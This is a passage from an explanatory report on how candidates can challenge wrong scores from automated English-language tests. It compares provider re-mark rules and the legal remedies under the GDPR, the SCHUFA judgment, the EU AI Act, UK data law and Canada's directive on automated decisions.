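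Allegheny County required staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding its risk score. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. The requirement creates a record, but it also makes agreeing with the score the easiest choice for a busy employee. A fairer rule would also require a short reason for a random sample of agreements.

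## Appeals and legal responsibility for a wrong score

Suppose the engineer with a UK job offer misses the visa minimum by half a band in reading and is sure the mark is wrong. She can pay the provider to check it, take the test again, complain to the Home Office, contact a regulator or sue. Only the provider can change the score, so she should contact the provider first, and soon, because some deadlines are as short as two weeks.

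### Asking the provider to mark the test again

| Test | What a candidate can challenge | Who looks again | Cost | Deadline | Can the score fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IELTS | Any or all of the four sections | Senior examiners for writing and speaking; less clear for reading and listening | A$240 in Australia, refunded if a score rises | Six weeks after the test date | No |
| PTE Academic | The whole test | A person | US$160, refunded if the overall score or a skill score changes | 14 days after the score appears | Yes |
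| TOEFL iBT | Speaking and writing only | Scoring specialists | US$80 for one section, US$160 for both | 30 days after the test date | Yes |
| Duolingo English Test | The official guide describes no re-mark | – | The price of a new test | – | – |

IELTS has the most generous rules. According to the British Council's *Request an IELTS re-mark*, a senior examiner who doesn't know the original scores marks the test again, and the result never goes down. IDP, which also helps run the test, promises an answer within two hours to 21 days in its *IELTS Enquiry on Results* (2024). But that document mentions examiners only for writing and speaking, so a candidate who disputes a reading score should ask whether a person will work from the question paper instead of the stored answer key. The fee varies by country, and IDP's *Enquiry on Results* lists it as S$185 in Singapore.

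A rule that scores can only rise on appeal makes it safer to complain, but it also inflates scores slightly. If the original mark and the re-mark have unrelated errors of the same typical size, keeping the higher one raises the score by an average of about 0.56 standard deviations of marking error, even when the original mark was fair.

Requesting a rescore is riskier for PTE Academic. Pearson's *Requesting a PTE Rescore or Technical Review* explains that a person rescores the entire test and that the new score permanently replaces the old one. Someone who narrowly missed the speaking minimum could gain points in speaking but fall below the minimum in writing. Candidates can ask only once, only about their latest test, and not if they have already booked another, so anyone who wants a rescore has to request it before booking a resit.

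Pearson also sells a $50 technical review, which checks the recordings of a candidate's speech for faults but cannot change the score. The review can take 15 business days, or about three weeks. A candidate who buys it first, to decide whether to pay $160 for a rescore, may miss the 14-day deadline for the rescore.

After a rescore, a candidate can appeal for $120 and then again for $150. Pearson's *PTE Appeals Policy* limits both appeals to whether the company followed its own procedures and the regulator's requirements, and nobody assesses the test again. The two stages can take 90 business days (18 weeks) if the candidate and Pearson both use all the time allowed, but the employer's certificate of sponsorship that the engineer needs for her visa application lasts only three months.

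TOEFL candidates have the least protection in reading and listening, the sections marked entirely by software. ETS's *Understanding TOEFL Scores* rules out any review or appeal of those scores. Candidates can request a review of their speaking and writing scores, but not if they have already asked ETS to send the scores to an institution, according to ETS's *TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin* (2026). The test fee includes four score reports, but candidates must choose the recipients before test day, so the rule as worded denies a review to anyone who uses them. Waiting for the scores and then sending them to four universities would cost $116, at the $29 per report listed in ETS's *TOEFL iBT Test Registration Fee*.

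Duolingo's *Official Guide for Test Takers* (2026) mentions appeals only for results that the company has refused to certify or has invalidated. Someone with a certified score who wants a different one can buy another test, up to three in 30 days. Duolingo's *What are the consequences for violating the rules* lets candidates appeal a finding of misconduct, but not the milder finding that the test environment may not have been secure. After the milder finding, they may retake the test if they have attempts left.

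Whether to choose a re-mark or a resit depends on what went wrong. A candidate who performed poorly because she slept badly needs a resit, since a re-mark would only confirm her result. If the software scored a candidate wrongly because of her accent, a PTE rescore is the better choice because a person does the scoring instead. Duolingo does not offer candidates a human rescore.

Publicly run tests can also restrict appeals. A social studies test in Norway allows appeals about procedural errors but not about the result, according to HK-dir's *Social studies test*. New Jersey Courts' *If I think I did better than my score indicates* describes a fairer arrangement for court interpreters. They cannot normally appeal a score either, but examiners automatically re-grade every test that falls close to a threshold. This helps candidates who can't afford a fee or don't suspect a mistake. Test providers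 could do the same, since they know the common cut scores.

### Going to the score user or a regulator

Complaining to the Home Office about a wrong score is unlikely to help. An applicant who is refused a work visa can usually ask for an administrative review, in which another officer checks whether the first one handled the case correctly. The first officer made no mistake if they accurately read the score they were given, even if that score was wrong. If the provider raises the score after the refusal, the applicant will normally have to apply and pay again.

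Universities have more freedom but may also send the applicant back to the provider. Istanbul Technical University's *Appeals Procedure* refers TOEFL takers to ETS and PTE takers to Pearson, and says a PTE score is unlikely to change because a machine grades most of the test. But a person does the rescoring, so this is a poor reason to discourage a request. The independent body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales does not deal with admissions.

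A regulator such as Ofqual doesn't re-mark individual tests. For the engineer, complaining to one is mainly useful because it might help reveal a fault that affects other people too.

### When the parties are in different countries

Suppose a student in Hanoi takes the TOEFL to apply to a German university, which rejects her because of a wrong listening score. ETS, in the United States, does not review listening scores. The university sees only the score. The education authorities in Vietnam and Germany do not mark the test and have no obvious power to correct the score.

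Data protection law doesn't fully solve this problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers the university wherever its applicants live. It doesn't automatically cover an American company that sold a test to someone in Vietnam, although it could if a European branch was involved. Under the GDPR, the student therefore has rights against the university, which knows nothing about the marking, but may have none against ETS.

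ETS's own procedures also depend on location. Before ETS cancels a score it doubts is valid, it gives people who tested in the United States written notice, a chance to respond and a choice of options that may include independent arbitration. In the TOEFL bulletin, ETS promises none of this to people who tested elsewhere, and nobody can appeal to ETS against a cancellation. ETS requires "substantial evidence" that a score is invalid, but defines this as a lower standard than the balance of probabilities, so it could cancel a score that is probably valid.

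### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

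Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this problem in a case about credit. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

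The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected that defence by applying three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court gave this word a broad meaning that can include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically from personal data.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

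Producing the score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it. Article 22 would then protect hardly anyone whose score came from a separate company.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about how banks behave, so the result depends heavily on the facts. Regulators have begun to apply the judgment. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for use in automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The Hamburg authority also applied the judgment's principles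 to finance that year.

### Whether a test score counts as a decision

The Court's reasoning fits a fixed cut score very well. Banks refused loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. An immigration officer who cannot depart from the required score must refuse every applicant who falls below it, unless an exemption applies. A test provider that says it only reports scores is making the same argument SCHUFA made.

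The second condition is harder to meet, because people mark some parts of some tests. Duolingo's test clearly meets it. In IELTS, an automatically marked reading section can by itself lead to a refusal if the applicant needs a minimum score in each skill, so it is reasonable to treat that section's score as the decision. PTE Academic is less clear because of its human reviews.

Article 22 can apply whether or not the software uses machine learning. Data Protection Hub's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* argues that the decision must involve some evaluation of the person, so a door that only compares fingerprints would not qualify. Matching answers to a key is about as mechanical, but the provider uses the matches to judge how well someone reads English. A test marked by answer key should therefore be able to meet the condition.

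There are good arguments for treating test scores differently from SCHUFA's credit scores. SCHUFA predicted a borrower's behaviour from that of similar people, while a reading test measures something the candidate has just done. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the Court based its conclusion on the score's influence, not on how SCHUFA calculated it. A test candidate also pays the provider for a score, whereas a loan applicant doesn't hire the credit agency. This matters more, because the provider could argue that the candidate consented to automated marking, or that it is necessary for their contract.

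Even then, the candidate would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A provider covered by the GDPR would find it difficult to reconcile those rights with refusing to review reading and listening scores, or with offering a resit as the only remedy. Charging a fee would also be a problem, because Article 12 requires organisations to act on such requests free of charge unless they are clearly unfounded or excessive. Securing these rights is the most useful consequence the judgment could have for candidates, but the Court was ruling on credit scores, and a provider would probably contest applying the judgment to test scores.

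The argument fails if the score user actually weighs the score with other evidence, as a university does when it interviews everyone just below its minimum score, or an employer does when reading every application. It still holds for an employer who reads only the 100 top-ranked résumés.

### What an explanation has to contain

People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the Court explained this phrase in a case about a customer in Austria whose mobile phone company refused him a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

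According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

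For example, the invented essay formula from earlier gave 2.6 to a 200-word essay that a human examiner thought short but well argued. If the cut score is 3.0, the provider could tell the writer that another 50 words with the same mix of vocabulary and errors would have earned a pass. She would then have grounds for a challenge, since 50 more words need not have improved the argument. But every candidate who receives such an explanation also learns how to raise a score without necessarily writing a better essay.

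The provider can't withhold information just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot set a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. The same procedure might suit reading tests, where a list of a candidate's marked answers would reveal questions the provider wants to reuse. Such a list could have exposed the fault in IELTS as soon as one careful candidate read it.

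An older judgment, *Nowak* (2017), also helps candidates in the EU. The Court held that written exam answers and an examiner's comments on them are personal data. Candidates can't use the ruling to correct wrong answers, but the Court accepted that the data could be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts. Some of the students in the TOEIC affair said something similar had happened to their recordings.

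### The EU AI Act

The GDPR mostly helps people after a decision. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on organisations before they use a system. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those intended for:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or training course, evaluating what students have learned, or detecting cheating in their tests
- filtering job applications and evaluating candidates
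- helping public authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, or to assess the risk a traveller poses

A résumé ranker or a program that scores job interviews clearly belongs on this list. The Act already bans most software that infers emotions at work or in education. An essay scorer sold for university admissions probably belongs on the list too, especially if universities apply a fixed minimum score. A language test that an applicant buys for a visa belongs less clearly, because the migration category covers systems used by public authorities or on their behalf. Software that summarizes asylum interviews, like the Home Office's, would much more clearly belong if an EU country used it.

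The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also state how accurate the system is and monitor it once it is in use. For systems used in education, employment and migration, the company normally assesses its own compliance. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that the system is being used to help make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system.

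The Act almost certainly doesn't cover answer-key marking, because it defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It normally covers a scorer that learned from human marks, but European Commission guidelines exclude some simple, long-established statistical methods, so it is unclear whether a formula like Page's is covered. The IELTS fault would not have broken any of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A score user therefore can't treat compliance with the Act as evidence that a test's marking works.

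Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. People significantly affected by a decision can also ask the organisation that made it to explain the part a high-risk system played. This right works in hiring, because the employer both uses the software and rejects the applicant. In language testing, the provider runs the software but the university makes the decision, so the university could say it never used an AI system and the provider could say it made no decision. A court might close this gap by applying the SCHUFA reasoning to the Act, but the Act doesn't do so explicitly.

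The Act does handle cross-border cases better than the GDPR. It can cover a company outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU, so the American company that scored the Hanoi student's essay could fall under the Act when a German university relies on the score.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to these uses. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old résumé ranker for years without these duties applying.

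### The UK's rules on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026. For most automated decisions, an organisation now needs only an ordinary lawful reason for using the data, rather than one of the three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

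In return, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

A visa officer may handle an application in person, but if she must refuse anyone below the cut score, her opinion of the applicant's English can't change the outcome. There is a good argument that her involvement in that part of the decision isn't meaningful. But winning that argument would do little for an applicant with a wrong score, since a second officer would apply the same rule to the same score. The applicant needs someone to intervene at the test provider, where the error happened.

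The SCHUFA judgment could help with that, but it came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. UK law also limits a candidate's access to evidence, because the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts candidates' exam answers from the right to see one's own data. The engineer can ask for her marks and any comments on them, but she can't use the Act to get her answers and compare them with the key.

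Someone who objects to how an organisation has used their data can complain to the organisation and then to the UK's data protection regulator, or go to court. But they first have to know that software was involved. According to *When is a decision automated?*, the public did not know about the Home Office's visa streaming tool for about five years.

### Canada's directive for federal decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds federal departments when they use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. It covers machine learning as well as simple rule-based software, which the AI Act leaves out. It also applies when a person makes the final decision, unlike the UK's safeguards.

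Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. This is a questionnaire about matters such as the system's design, its data and how serious and reversible its effects are. The answers give a percentage of the maximum risk score, which places the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Who may make the final decision |
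|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | The system or a person |
| II | 26–50% | The system or a person |
| III | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | A person |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for outside review and explanation. Departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

A department can lower a system's risk score by 15 per cent if it earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions. A system at 55 per cent would fall to about 47 per cent, from level III to level II, and the department could then let it make final decisions. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but these include consultation and documentation, which don't make a refusal any less serious for the applicant. The department also fills in the questionnaire about its own system.

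The directive binds the immigration department but not the companies whose language tests it accepts. Canadian law treats the test score as conclusive, so an applicant who challenges the department's decision still can't get an officer to reconsider the score. The directive also doesn't create a separate regulator to hear complaints, so applicants have to use whatever appeal exists for the decision or ask the Federal Court to review it.

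| Rules | Who must act | Who can complain | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An organisation that makes automated decisions, including one whose score others rely on heavily | The person affected, to a data protection authority or a court | Scores that people genuinely weigh with other evidence; many providers outside the EU |
| EU AI Act | The system's developer and the organisation using it | Anyone, to a market surveillance authority | Answer keys; many older systems |
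| UK data law | The organisation that makes the decision | The person affected, to the organisation, the regulator or a court | Decisions with meaningful human involvement; access to exam answers |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The person affected, through the usual appeal or court review | Test providers, universities and private employers |

### Who pays for the consequences

A corrected certificate does not restore the job the engineer lost while waiting for it. To win compensation, she would have to show that someone was legally at fault and that the fault cost her the job. A fixed cut score makes it easier to show that the fault cost her the job. If her correct score meets the minimum and she met every other requirement, the error clearly caused the refusal. By contrast, a job applicant whom a faulty program ranked 140th instead of 90th can show only that she lost a chance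 of being hired.

Fault is harder to prove. UK consumer law requires a business to provide a service with reasonable care, and the business can't remove that duty in its terms. Releasing marking software without adequate testing would be a strong example of carelessness. But a single harsh essay mark is a matter of academic judgement, which English courts are reluctant to reconsider. Another country's law may also govern a contract signed abroad. ETS's terms exclude liability for holding, cancelling or failing to report scores, but that clause doesn't mention marking errors, so it may not protect ETS against a claim for one.

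The GDPR lets people claim compensation from an organisation that harms them by breaking the regulation, including by processing inaccurate data. The AI Act has no compensation scheme. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, include software for the first time, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data. They do not cover the loss of a salary or university place unless it results from one of these.

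The score user usually escapes responsibility because it relied in good faith on a certificate that looked correct. The Home Office would find this harder to argue about its own English test, the HOELT, because the contractor would be marking tests on the department's behalf. The department could settle the matter in the contract and the immigration rules by requiring free re-marks and agreeing to reopen any application it refused because of a score that the contractor later raised, without charging a new fee.
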